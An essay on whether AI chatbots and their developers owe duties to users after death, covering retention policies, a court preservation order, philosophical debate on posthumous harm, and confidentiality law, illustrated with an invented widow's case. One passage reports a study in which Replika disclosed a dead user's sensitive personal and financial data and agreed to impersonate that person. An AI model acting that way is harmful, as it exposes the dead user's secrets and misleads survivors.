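# Do an AI system's obligations to a user continue after the user dies?

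## What does a user leave behind with an AI system, and who might owe them something?

The companies that run AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store users' conversations. People ask these chatbots about their health, money and families, and some tell them things they have told nobody else. When a user dies, the conversations usually stay in storage and become part of the person's *digital remains*, meaning all the data by or about a person that still exists after their death.

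Neither ethics nor law has settled whether anyone still has an obligation to the dead user about that record. Some philosophers hold that death ends every claim a person had, while others think a promise or a secret can bind the living long afterwards. Doctors and lawyers have long had rules about the secrets of dead patients and clients. Privacy statutes mostly protect the living, and AI companies have only begun to write procedures for a user's death. The question becomes practical when relatives ask for the conversations, the company wants to train new models on them, or somebody wants a *recreation*, an AI system made to speak, write or look like a particular dead person.

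### The forms in which a disclosure survives

The most obvious thing a user leaves behind is the *transcript*, the stored text of both sides of their conversations with an AI system. The user can read it by logging in, and so can anyone else who has the password or an unlocked phone. The *developer*, the company that trains the model and holds the user's records, can read it too. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says authorised staff and contractors may open user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, or, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers read some chats, which Google disconnects from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors. A living user can delete a transcript at any time.

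*Stored memory* is a separate set of notes or summaries about a user that the system writes from past conversations and consults in later ones. ChatGPT keeps a running summary and, in some versions, a list of individual saved memories. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page current in October 2026, warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it. To remove a fact, the user has to delete the memory, the chat where the fact first came up, and any file or connected app that also contains it. Anyone logged in to the account can open the summary or ask the chatbot what it remembers. For a curious relative, this is much quicker than reading two years of chats but less reliable, because the summary leaves things out and is worded by the system.

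Developers also keep *de-identified copies* of conversations, from which they have removed the name and the link to an account. In its *Europe privacy policy* of 24 August 2026, OpenAI says that it may share de-identified data with third parties and promises not to re-identify it unless the law requires that. Deleting a chat does not delete a copy that OpenAI had already separated from the account, and no relative could ask for that copy by the user's name. News organisations suing OpenAI allege that it had built up a database of about 78 million such conversations for internal analysis, Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. Even without a name, the family might recognise a long account of a particular illness and a particular family quarrel if they ever came across it.

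What a *trained model* retains of a user's writing is the hardest remnant to describe. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model rather than storing conversations in it, so most of what one person wrote leaves only a diffuse trace. But models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text, which anyone using the model could in principle extract. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a deleted chat will not be used in future training, but its data stays in training runs already under way and in models already trained. Whether developers can remove it afterwards is a technical problem that belongs with the question of training.

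### How long the companies keep it

OpenAI (*Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, November 2026 version) and Anthropic (*Can you delete data sent via Claude?*) keep saved chats in a personal account until the user removes them. Google sets a time limit by default.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT), August and November 2026 | Anthropic (Claude), July 2026 | Google (Gemini), June and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
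| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| After the user deletes a chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Chats that human reviewers have read stay for up to 3 years |
| Copies kept for training | De-identified chats survive deletion; no period given | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | Reviewed chats, for up to 3 years |
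| Suspected misuse | Longer, with no fixed period | Up to 2 years for the text, 7 years for the safety scores | Longer where security requires it |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | No separate period given | 72 hours |

None of these rules sets a deletion deadline that starts when the user dies. OpenAI lists ChatGPT conversations under the heading "Information we retain until you delete it". That is a reasonable promise to a living person who wants control, but a dead user cannot delete anything, so OpenAI can keep their conversations indefinitely under the same rule. This can happen without anyone at the company deciding to keep them.

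Gemini instead deletes chats after 18 months by default, whether or not anyone acts. This protects a dead user's secrets fairly well, but it can delete chats the family may want before they think to ask for them. The protection is also partial, because the instructions a user has saved for Gemini stay until the user deletes them, and reviewed chats have a separate three-year limit.

Survivors can sometimes have a dead user's account deleted. According to OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account*, deletion normally requires the email address or phone number linked to the account, but people dealing with an account holder's death can ask OpenAI's support staff to delete it without access to the email. The decision then rests with OpenAI and whoever happens to contact it.

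The date of death can also matter. Anthropic introduced its five-year period for training data in autumn 2025, and *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) limits the change to new or resumed chats. A user who died before the change could not resume a chat, so it does not apply to their conversations.

### When a court ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats

Even a user who deletes everything before dying cannot be certain that the data is gone. All three companies reserve the right to keep data for legal reasons, and in 2025 a lawsuit showed how broadly that right can apply.

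The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. The Times and other news plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduced their work, and they objected that OpenAI was still deleting some of them. At a conference in January 2025, the magistrate judge, Ona T. Wang, refused to order OpenAI to keep all the logs, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI opposed a "preserve everything" order, citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

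On 13 May, with no assurance that OpenAI would set the material aside voluntarily, Judge Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those it would delete at a user's request or because a privacy law required it. OpenAI asked her to reconsider. She declined within days because it was too early to weigh the burden of preserving the logs against the need for them, as Maatman, Donoho and Ryan recount in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. The order covered the free and paid personal versions of ChatGPT, the Team plan for small groups, and most businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers whose contracts provide that OpenAI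 stores nothing.

OpenAI's duty to keep preserving new data ended as of 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), entered on 9 October. OpenAI could then resume deleting new data, except logs linked to web domains that the plaintiffs had named. It still had to keep what it had already preserved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A 22 October update to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) described the remaining store as user data from April to September 2025, which only a small, audited legal and security team could access, and only for legal purposes. In July 2026 the plaintiffs asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs, according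 to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The parties were still litigating in September, according to The New Indian Express' *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026).

Neither order treats dead users differently from living ones. An American who cleared their ChatGPT history in June 2025 and died that August would have believed the conversations were gone, although OpenAI was under orders to keep them. The access limits probably kept this person's secrets safe. But a developer's promise to delete data always has an exception for legal requirements, and so does any duty to a dead user that depends on that promise.

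### Who might bear a duty

To ask what "the AI system" owes a dead user is to run together three candidates with very different powers.

The *model as it answers* is the trained program that produces replies. It may receive a request about a dead user before any employee knows of the death. In *Dead Men Tell No Tales*, van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou (2025) put such requests to ChatGPT and to Replika, a companion app. ChatGPT referred requests for deletion or account transfer to the company, and declined to disclose personal data or impersonate the dead person. It also indicated that someone with access to the account could have the history deleted, with no check that the user had died. Replika disclosed sensitive personal and financial information and agreed to the impersonation. These are preliminary results from two products, and a later version of either might behave differently. They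 still suggest that the model's conduct matters, since the two products responded so differently to the same requests.

The model itself may not owe anybody anything. A sceptic can say that only a being that can understand a promise can have obligations, and that a model that keeps a secret is just the means by which its developer fulfils the developer's own duty. Even if the model does have obligations, it has limited power to meet them. It can decline to repeat a secret to the person typing, but it cannot stop the developer from handing over the transcript. It also cannot tell that the person typing is the user's son unless something in the conversation reveals it.

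The *developer* has most of the power. It sets the retention periods, responds to relatives and courts, and chooses what to train on. It can also make contracts that courts can enforce, so we can assign it a duty without first settling whether machines have minds.

A *business that builds on the model* is easy to overlook. A counselling service or companion app may send its users' messages to a model that another company trained, and its users may never learn which company. OpenAI's European privacy policy does not apply to content that OpenAI processes for such customers. OpenAI states that these businesses control how long their own applications keep content, and that it normally keeps its own logs of the traffic for 30 days. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* named the commercial customer as the controller, the term in European law for the party that decides why and how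 to use personal data. So a family that writes to the model's developer may have the wrong company. A small firm with no procedure for a user's death could hold the fullest record of what the dead person said.

### Four candidate duties

The later sections test four possible duties. Someone who thinks we owe the dead nothing will either reject all four or accept them for the sake of living users who want to know how companies will treat their records after they die.

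The duty *to keep a confidence* forbids passing on what the user said in private. It can bind the model, the developer and the business, and it is the duty at issue when a son asks what his dead parent told the system.

The duty *to use disclosures only as the user allowed* applies even when a use reveals nothing to anyone. A developer could train a model on a dead woman's conversations without anyone learning her secrets, but she might still have a complaint if she had allowed her conversations to be used only to answer her questions.

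The duty *to follow instructions left behind* applies to wills and account settings, and perhaps to messages typed into the chat. It is unclear whether a user who tells the model "delete all this if I die" has also told the company, since no employee may ever read the message.

The duty *not to misrepresent the person* matters most for recreations, but it also applies to the chatbot the person used. If a relative logs in and asks whether the dead user had forgiven somebody, the chatbot's reply is a claim about a person who can no longer correct it.

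These duties can conflict. A recreation that conceals its subject's illness may give a false picture of her last years, but mentioning the illness breaks her confidence. The proposals of van Kempen and colleagues can conflict in a similar way. They want companies to delete a dead user's data and remove its influence from models, to let heirs the user has designated control the data, and to restrict later uses to purposes with consent. Deleting the data would leave the heirs nothing to control, so someone has to decide which proposal takes priority, and the user, who would be the obvious person to decide, no longer can.

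### An invented case

The rest of the discussion uses one invented case. Marian, a widow with two grown children, used a chatbot on an ordinary personal account for two years. She told it about an illness that she hid from her children, and about a quarrel with her brother, who is still alive. She kept her chats, left the memory feature on and never looked at the training setting. She died without telling anyone what should happen to the conversations.

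The dead user's son has learned the cause of death and wants the transcript of her conversations, to find out how long she knew she was ill and why she did not tell him. The developer wants to train on the conversations, because two years of candid talk about living with an illness could help a later model answer other patients. Her daughter wants a recreation of her mother, built from the same text, to talk to in the evenings.

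Marian's brother has asked for nothing and may not know the record exists, though much of it is about him. Marian's silence also leaves it unclear what she permitted. OpenAI, for example, trains on personal ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. On such a service, the developer could say that Marian had agreed to this, and her children could answer that she had only left the default setting unchanged.

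## Can a person who has died be owed anything?

Many people think it is wrong to break a promise to a friend, or to spread the friend's secrets, even after the friend has died. It is harder to say whom these acts wrong, since a dead person feels nothing and, unless there is an afterlife, no longer exists. Philosophers began to discuss the problem at length only recently. According to *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood, 2026), the first may have been Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, in a 1974 paper. Much of the debate since then concerns *posthumous interests*, which a person has while alive but which are fulfilled or not depending on what happens after death. Marian had such an interest if she wanted her illness to stay secret even after her death.

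Philosophers have argued mostly about whether the dead can be harmed, because harming people is the most familiar way of wronging them. If nothing we do now can harm Marian, a duty to her needs some other basis.

### The Epicurean argument

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us. He was writing about death itself, but his reasoning extends to whatever happens afterwards. One version depends on what a person can feel. Adapted from the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), it runs:

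1. Only experiences are good or bad for a person in themselves.
2. Anything else is bad for her only if it gives her bad experiences.
3. Nothing that happens after her death gives her any experiences.
4. So nothing that happens after her death is bad for her.

Critics mostly attack the first premise. Thomas Nagel imagined a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but treat him politely to his face. He never finds out and never suffers for it, yet many people would say something bad has happened to him. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked while you floated in a tank. Many people think they would be better off living the same life for real, even though they could not tell the difference from inside.

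The second premise also needs revising because, as Nagel pointed out, an event can be bad for someone by preventing good experiences. But the revised premise still does not show that a disclosure after Marian's death would harm her, since it could not deprive her of any good experiences she would otherwise have had.

A stronger version leaves experience out and relies on existence:

1. A state of affairs is bad in itself for a person at a given time only if she exists at that time.
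2. People stop existing when they die.
3. So nothing is bad in itself for a dead person after her death.
4. Nothing that happens after her death can make an earlier time worse for her.
5. So nothing that happens after her death is bad for her.

The words "in itself" matter in the first premise. A company that dumps toxic waste near a house may well harm a child born there two years later, even though the child did not exist at the time. But the bad thing is the child's illness, which occurs while the child exists. Marian has died, so there is no later time at which a disclosure could affect her.

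Anyone who believes in an afterlife will reject the second premise. Some philosophers also reject it because they think a person continues to exist for a while as a corpse. This makes little difference to the argument, since a corpse cannot fare well or badly.

Nagel's example of the betrayed man does not answer this second version, because the man exists even though he does not know about the betrayal. *Speaking of the Dead*, a paper on why we should care about dead people's reputations, raises this objection to arguments that move straight from secret betrayals to posthumous ones. A defender of posthumous harm has to deny the first premise or the fourth.

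### Denying the harm and keeping the duty

Ernest Partridge, an American philosopher who answered Feinberg in 1981, accepted the Epicurean conclusion. "Nothing happens to the dead," he wrote. He applied the same standard to the living, and held that if strangers in a distant place tell lies about you that never affect your life, they have not harmed you. He still thought it was wrong to tell such lies, slander the dead or break promises to them.

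Partridge begins with the fact that people can imagine the world after their death and care about it while they are alive. Alfred Nobel wanted his fortune to support science, literature and peace. If his family had overturned the will and spent the money on hospitals, Nobel's life would have been no different, but everyone else would have had less assurance that their own wills would be honored. In a society that overturned wills whenever it suited the survivors, Nobel would probably not have made one. The living therefore have good reason to maintain the practice of respecting the wishes of the dead, which Partridge treated as part of a social contract that binds each generation.

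In 1987, Joan Callahan also argued that the dead cannot be harmed, because no one is left to be harmed. She thought that when we feel someone has harmed a dead person, we are picturing that person as they were in life. On her view, wills deserve respect because of what they do for living people, who want to provide for their families after they die.

These accounts preserve most of our ordinary judgments but change whom we owe the duty to. A man who keeps a deathbed promise to his father usually thinks he owes it to his father, and he may never have considered public confidence in promises. Partridge accepted that decent people think this way, but he held that the social practice could justify their thinking so even if nobody has it in mind when keeping a promise.

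### The living person as the victim

In *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984), George Pitcher replied to the Epicurean argument, and Feinberg adopted much the same view that year. Pitcher distinguished the dead person from the person who was once alive, as Hauskeller (2017) explains in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*. On his account, a disclosure after Marian's death harms the living woman who typed about her illness, not her corpse or dust, which cannot suffer a misfortune.

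On this account, a person is harmed when their more important desires or interests are defeated. This can happen without the person knowing. If a father wants his son to live, the son's death defeats that desire at once, even if the news takes weeks to arrive. Pitcher extended the point with the example of the philosopher George Berkeley, whose son William died at 14. Suppose William had a genetic condition that was always going to kill him young. Then throughout his years as a father, Berkeley had the misfortune of having a son who would die young, whether or not he knew it. Pitcher argued that Berkeley would have had the same misfortune while alive even if he had died before William.

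The example is persuasive partly because the boy already had the condition while his father was alive. No comparable fact settles in advance whether somebody will disclose Marian's secret. Her transcript may stay unopened for ten years until an employee decides to read it.

Walter Ott objects in Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* that Pitcher's definition of harm is too broad, because it implies that a teacher who grades fairly harms the weak student, and that anyone who ends a relationship harms the person they leave. Pitcher could accept that these are harms and add that they are justified. Derek Parfit's case is harder to answer. He imagined meeting a stranger with a disease thought to be fatal and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. Years later the stranger recovers, but Parfit never hears of it. It seems absurd to say that Parfit's life has gone better. A common revision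 counts only desires about one's own life, or only aims that one has done something to achieve. Marian's wish for secrecy would count under either version, since the illness was hers and she tried to hide it.

### When would the harm happen?

Suppose somebody discloses Marian's illness in 2030, four years after her death. If the disclosure harms her in 2030, it harms someone who no longer exists. If it harms her in 2026, while she is still alive, the effect seems to come before its cause. Those who deny that the dead can be harmed say that both answers are impossible and that there is no third.

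Feinberg gave the first answer in the 1970s. He said that harm happens to a person's interests, and that some interests outlive the person. By 1984 he had withdrawn this, because it treated interests "as if each interest were a little person in its own right". Other philosophers have proposed other things that could survive to be harmed. Daniel Sperling suggests a non-material "Human Subject" that always exists, and Christopher Frugé once suggested that people continue after death as abstract objects. It is doubtful that an abstract object can be badly off, or that Marian would be badly off if it were. Frugé has since rejected the premise that a person must exist at the time something is bad for them.

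Pitcher gave the second answer and denied that it requires backward causation. In Heathwood's illustration, Mia smokes a cigarette and announces that it is her last. Five years later she smokes another. The later cigarette makes it true that the earlier one was not her last, but it does not cause anything in the past. Similarly, a disclosure in 2030 would make it true that Marian, while alive, had a desire that would go unfulfilled. If having such a desire is bad for a person, it was bad for Marian while she had it.

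Hauskeller does not think this works. He argues that if it was already true in 2026 that the secret would come out, then it had to come out, and nothing about the future is open. But the step from "it will happen" to "it must happen" needs a separate argument. An employee who opens the transcript in 2030 may do so freely, even if it was already true that he would choose to. A philosopher who thinks that claims about the future are not yet true or false can say instead that Marian's desire acquires the property of having failed only in 2030. That position avoids backward causation but has other difficulties.

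Callahan raised a related worry that if the employee harms Marian in 2026, he would seem to be blameworthy then, before he has done anything. Raymond Belliotti answered that blame can begin with the act even if the harm comes earlier, which seems right.

Hauskeller's other objection is more troubling. If events after a person's death affect how well her life went, then how well it went is never settled. An author's masterpiece might burn after her death. Two centuries later somebody might discover a copy and make her famous, and a thousand years after that everyone might forget her again. It is odd to think that her life keeps switching between good and bad. Pitcher could reply that her life had one value all along, which later generations were slow to discover, but then nobody could know how well any life had gone until the end of history. Kultgen (2022), in *Posthumous Repugnancy*, adds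 that enough minor posthumous harms could turn an exceptionally good life into one not worth living. A developer can copy a transcript without limit. If each new reader does Marian a small harm, the harms from a million readers might outweigh everything good that happened to her, which is very hard to believe.

A third answer is that the harm has no date. This fits some facts about a whole life, such as its being shorter than another. It does not fit headaches, which are bad for us while we have them, and it seems arbitrary to say that the harm of ridicule has a date only if the victim is alive.

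### Levenbook's alternative

In 1984 Barbara Baum Levenbook argued against the principle that people who no longer exist cannot be harmed. If death is the first moment at which a person no longer exists, the principle implies that killing someone does not harm them. Murder obviously harms its victim, so she concluded that the principle must be wrong. An opponent can answer that being killed makes a person's life as a whole worse by cutting it short, whereas a disclosure after death takes away no good years. One can therefore consistently think that death harms people and that nothing afterwards does.

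In 2013 Levenbook argued that some posthumous harm does not depend on what the victim wanted. She began with a woman who is sexually abused while in a coma. The abuse degrades her although she feels nothing, and Levenbook held that degradation is bad for a person in itself. Someone who abuses a corpse degrades the person whose corpse it is, so the dead can suffer this harm too.

This view helps in Marian's case because nobody knows exactly what she wanted to happen after her death. But it is a stretch to call every disclosure of a medical fact degrading. Levenbook also set aside the question of when the harm occurs, which is harder for her to answer than for Pitcher. He can point to the time when Marian had the desire, but Levenbook's kind of harm may not involve a desire. Critics of such views also find it strange to call something bad for a person if she would never have cared about it,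 even if rational and fully informed.

### Boonin's defence and Taylor's objections

David Boonin's *Dead Wrong* (2019) gives the fullest defence of the desire-based view. The University of Colorado Boulder's summary, *David Boonin's Book "Dead Wrong"* (2019), sets out his argument in three steps: an act can wrongfully harm a living person without affecting her conscious experience; if so, defeating her desires is one way of wrongfully harming her; and if that is so, an act can wrongfully harm her even when it takes place after her death. Boonin's claim is therefore about wrongs as well as welfare. According to Chan's review, *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, the book holds both that our lives go worse when others frustrate our wishes about what happens after our death, and that those who do so may have wronged us.

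Someone can accept only the first step. Secret betrayal may be bad because betrayal is bad, whatever the victim wants, in which case it does not show that defeated desires are harmful in general. The last step also needs an explanation of why it makes no difference that the victim no longer exists, something like Pitcher's treatment of timing.

James Stacey Taylor, who has written at length against posthumous harm, objects to this argument. He grants that later events can make earlier claims true, as Mia's second cigarette does. But he says that defenders of posthumous harm still have to show that a fact about how well a person fares, such as "this was bad for her", can depend on the future as unproblematically as a fact about a cigarette, such as "this was her last cigarette". Heathwood thinks they can show this. If having a desire that fails is bad for you, and a later event makes it true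 that your desire fails, he sees no mystery left to explain. That seems a good reply to anyone who accepts that having a desire that fails is bad for you, but Taylor does not, because he holds that only experiences are good or bad for us in themselves. His disagreement with Boonin is therefore about whether Nagel's betrayed man is harmed, and the puzzles about time do not settle it.

Boonin would face another problem even if Taylor were wrong about experience. Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old who wants to spend his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster. At fifty he no longer wants to go, and it seems silly to say that he loses anything by staying home. A dead person's wishes are all past wishes too. Parfit pointed out that some wishes depend on our still having them later, while others do not. The boy probably wanted the ride on the assumption that he would still like roller coasters,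 whereas people's wish to be cremated does not depend on their still having it when the time comes. But even if the boy had insisted that he wanted the ride whether or not he later changed his mind, it would still seem harmless to ignore his wish.

The fact that dead people never change their minds doesn't by itself show that their wishes keep their force, since we would also ignore the boy's wish if he had lost it through a blow to the head. Another suggestion is that past harms are real but give us little reason to act now, just as most of us would rather have had ten hours of pain yesterday than face one hour tomorrow. On this view, people can be harmed after they die, but the harm is unimportant. Munch, a philosopher at Aarhus University, starts from the assumption that we should respect the privacy of dead people and argues that we should sometimes respect the privacy of our own past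 selves as well. If he is right, an old wish for secrecy can still bind us, though perhaps an old wish for a roller-coaster ride cannot.

Marian's wish is uncertain for a more ordinary reason. She may have hidden her illness to keep her children from worrying while she was alive, and not have minded their learning about it later. In that case, disclosing it after her death does not defeat any desire she had. On the desire-based view, whether she is still owed secrecy depends on what she wanted, which she may never have recorded.

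### Duties that do not depend on harm

A promise may still bind after the person who received it has died. Pitcher thought it obvious that we can wrong the dead by breaking our word to them, and Hauskeller agrees, even though he doesn't think the dead can be harmed. He compares wronging someone to remembering them, which we can do when they no longer exist, and harming someone to kicking them, which we cannot. Breaking the promise would be wrong because of what the person was told while alive, but it would not make her life any worse.

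Taylor denies that we can wrong the dead at all, and a sceptic can ask how anyone can violate the rights of a person who no longer exists. The best answer seems to be that the promise to Marian created the obligation while she was alive, and that nothing has cancelled it since. Normally the person who received a promise can release you from it, but Marian no longer can, so her death makes the promise more rigid.

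It is hard to identify a promise that was made to Marian. The closest thing she received was probably the developer's privacy terms, which would prohibit some uses of her transcript and permit others. If the chatbot told her that a secret was safe with it, someone would have to show that the developer had authorized it to make promises for the company.

Another reason for a developer to keep a dead user's secrets is that doing so helps living users. Someone who is ill may want to ask a chatbot about symptoms she is hiding from her family. If she expects her secrets to become available when she dies, she may leave out the most important fact and get worse advice. A reliable rule of secrecy after death therefore benefits her while she is alive. Doctors' and lawyers' duties to keep secrets after a patient or client dies may rest partly on the same reasoning.

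The reason holds even if nothing can harm her once she is dead. She cares what her children will think of her, and she can do so without believing that she will be aware of it. But *Speaking of the Dead* observes that such an argument gives us a reason to be careful about the dead, not a reason to care about them. The argument also depends on what living people want. Few of us worry about what strangers will think of us in three hundred years, so a rule that protected secrets for a century might reassure nearly everyone.

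The argument that breaching a dead user's confidence would shake the confidence of living users seems to fail altogether when the breach stays secret, since nobody hears about it. But a developer could not reassure its users with a policy of protecting their conversations after death except when it is sure of not getting caught. If it follows that policy privately while advertising a stricter one, it deceives the people who are still confiding in it, and they have a complaint even if they never discover the deception.

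Edina Harbinja, a legal scholar, uses wills to argue for post-mortem privacy, the protection of a person's private information after death. As Royer (2021) summarises the argument in *Post-Mortem Privacy 2.0*, people who reject this protection because the dead cannot suffer harm should also reject wills, since a dead person cannot suffer from the wrong division of her property either. The argument applies to anyone who thinks that reason is enough to settle the question, but not to Partridge, who thinks wills matter because of the living. He could defend privacy in the same way, but he would have to show that people value keeping their conversations secret after they die as they value control over their property.

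Obligations to the dead could also rest on *respect for the person who lived*. De Baets (2023), in *Posthumous Dignity of Dead Persons*, argues that we owe the dead respect and protection because they are past human beings with posthumous dignity, while denying that we can, strictly speaking, harm them. Immanuel Kant similarly held that slander wrongs the dead person, and that anyone may take up the defence, even someone unconnected to the family. He called this "as strange as it is undeniable" and admitted that he could not explain how it was possible. The easiest explanation is again that we are respecting someone who existed, as we can admire Socrates now. It is less clear whether admiration for a past person can support a strict duty to keep her secrets. Kant's own rule would not protect Marian much, because he was concerned with false accusations and allowed well-founded criticism of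 the dead.

*Duties to survivors* do not depend on whether the dead can be owed anything. A disclosure could distress Marian's daughter, or start a new quarrel with the brother whose conduct Marian described. These duties are real and sometimes strong, but we owe them to the survivors. They can also conflict with Marian's wishes, as when her son says that he would suffer less if he could read what she wrote.

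### Treating conversations like human remains

In 2018 *An Ethical Framework for the Digital Afterlife Industry*, by Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi, proposed another basis for owing something to the dead. Floridi had argued that a person's information partly makes up who they are, and is therefore more like a part of the body than a possession. Öhman and Floridi concluded that we should treat digital remains as an informational corpse. Their model was the professional codes of archaeology and museums, which require respect for human remains even when no relative is left to object. On this view a company must not treat the data of the dead merely as a means to profit.

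The proposal avoids a weakness in the argument from living users, because a museum's duty towards a skeleton does not depend on living people fearing that their own remains will be displayed. Spitale and Germani (2025) similarly write in *The Making of Digital Ghosts* that we might feel digital remains deserve respect much as physical remains do. They count consent and dignity among the main ethical issues in recreating a dead person. Burkett (2026), in *Does AI-Resurrection Harm the Dead?*, likewise starts from funeral wishes when discussing a film that uses AI to show the late actor Val Kilmer.

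The comparison does not explain why remains deserve respect. *Speaking of the Dead* notes that people who think we can wrong the dead by abusing their bones do not usually think we wrong the bones themselves. If mistreating a body is wrong because it insults the person whose body it was, Öhman and Floridi need one of the accounts already described. If it is wrong because it upsets the living, their proposal has the same limits as other duties to survivors.

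A transcript also differs from a body in ways that affect what respect would require. A machine wrote half of Marian's, and some of her half is about her brother, who might reasonably say that it contains as much of him as of her. A transcript may also exist as several copies in different systems. Even respect for a corpse allows quite a lot, including cutting it open to learn why the person died. A developer could argue that training a model on Marian's conversations resembles medical research on a body, and critics could answer that medical schools usually ask donors first. Comparing a transcript to a corpse raises this dispute but does not settle it.

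### Reading Marian's illness to strangers

Suppose that a year after Marian's death an employee of the developer reads her messages about the illness aloud over lunch. He gives her name, but none of his colleagues had heard of her, and her family, other users and the press never find out. The case removes the usual bad consequences, so it shows what objections, if any, each account still supports.

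| Account | Does the reading wrong anyone? | Does the wrong fade with time? |
|---|---|---|
| Only experiences can be bad for us (Epicurus, Taylor) | It does not harm Marian, and Taylor would add that it does not wrong her | There is nothing to fade |
| Defeated desires (Pitcher, Feinberg, Boonin) | It harms Marian if she wanted strangers not to know | No |
| Degradation (Levenbook) | It harms Marian only if exposing her illness degrades her | No |
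| Promises | It wrongs Marian if the developer's terms ruled it out | Not until the promise runs out |
| Security of living users (Partridge) | It breaks a rule on which living users rely | It can, once the case is too old to concern them |
| Respect for a past person (De Baets) | Probably, because it treats her illness as entertainment | No |
| Duties to survivors | No, since none of them learns of it | There is nothing to fade |
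| Digital remains as a corpse (Öhman and Floridi) | Probably, for the same reason | Unclear |

The desire-based account gives an uncertain result in Marian's case. She hid her illness from her children, but she may not have minded strangers hearing about it. Some people tell a stranger on a train what they would never tell their family. She may also never have formed any wish about conversations at a technology company's lunch table. Defenders of the account could say that she wanted control over her medical history in general, as many people do, but that would be a guess.

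The developer's promise is a firmer basis for an answer. The developer's terms mention employees opening conversations to investigate abuse, but reading one out at lunch is outside any purpose Marian accepted, whatever she privately felt about strangers. If the developer had made no promise, this ground would disappear, and a company could avoid the duty by promising less. The interest of living users then becomes more important, because it gives us a reason to want developers to make such promises.

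*Speaking of the Dead* argues that the date of someone's death makes no moral difference. If the person we slander is the one who once lived, then slandering Cleopatra is as wrong as slandering Princess Diana, apart from the distress to Diana's family. We feel closer to Diana, but that does not decide who has a claim on us. The same reasoning applies to secrets. If reading Marian's secrets a year after her death wrongs her, then reading them two hundred years after her death wrongs her just as much.

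Museums, however, display Egyptian mummies and would not display someone buried last year. They may be wrong about the mummies, or there may be stronger reasons to display a mummy than a recent corpse. A historian in 2226 who wanted to know how people lived with illness in the 2020s would have a much better reason to open Marian's transcript than the employee at lunch has. Marian's claim could be as strong as ever and still be outweighed by the historian's reason.

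## Does a confidant's duty of secrecy outlast the person who confided, and is an AI system such a confidant?

Doctors, lawyers and therapists have had to decide what to do with the secrets of the dead, even though philosophers disagree about whether the dead can be wronged. Two kinds of rule apply. A *duty of confidentiality* limits what a confidant may tell anyone, so a doctor who sells a patient's story to a newspaper breaks it. An *evidentiary privilege* limits what a court can force people to reveal. If Marian's son asked for her secrets, only confidentiality would protect them, but privilege would matter if he went to court.

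### A dead client's lawyer

In 1993 Vincent Foster, the deputy White House counsel, sought legal representation from the lawyer James Hamilton because several investigations were starting into the firing of the White House travel staff. Hamilton took handwritten notes at their meeting. Nine days later Foster killed himself. A federal grand jury later demanded the notes at the request of Kenneth Starr, the independent counsel, who was looking into whether anyone had committed crimes during the earlier investigations. Hamilton and his firm refused to hand them over.

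An appeals court sided with Starr. It thought few clients would hold back because of a small chance that a criminal investigation might reach their words after they died, and it wanted judges to weigh the importance of the information in each case. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision, six to three, in *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* (1998). The majority held that clients may fear disclosure after death as much as disclosure in life. The Los Angeles Times (1998) quoted Chief Justice William Rehnquist as saying they may worry about "reputation, civil liability or possible harm to friends and family". Clients also can't tell, while talking, whether a prosecutor will one day find the conversation important, so a privilege that depended on importance would do little to reassure them.

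When heirs fight over a will, courts have long allowed evidence of what the dead client told the lawyer. The majority in *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* said that this exception to the privilege carries out the client's intentions. O'Connor (1998), dissenting, answered that it sometimes defeats those intentions, since a man might want to provide for an illegitimate child without anyone learning that the child exists. She accepted that the privilege ordinarily survives death. But she argued that death removes the client's risk of prosecution and shrinks the other risks of disclosure. It also makes the evidence harder to replace, because prosecutors can no longer give the client immunity and compel him to testify. The case that troubled her most was a dead client who had confessed to a crime for which someone else is now on trial. Even the side defending the privilege conceded that an exception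 might be right there. She also cited California, where the privilege lasts only until the estate is wound up.

Neither side had much evidence about how clients behave. The majority put the burden of proof on Starr because he wanted to narrow a rule that courts had accepted for more than a century. Anyone who wants a court to create a new privilege carries the burden instead, so chatbot users would have to meet it.

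### A dead patient's doctor

Doctors who take the pledge in the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Geneva* (2017) promise to respect patients' secrets "even after the patient has died", with no end date. Under the US federal health-privacy rule, hospitals and doctors must protect a patient's records for 50 years after death, according to the US health department's guide *Health Information of Deceased Individuals*. The department presents this period as a compromise between the privacy of surviving relatives and the needs of historians and biographers.

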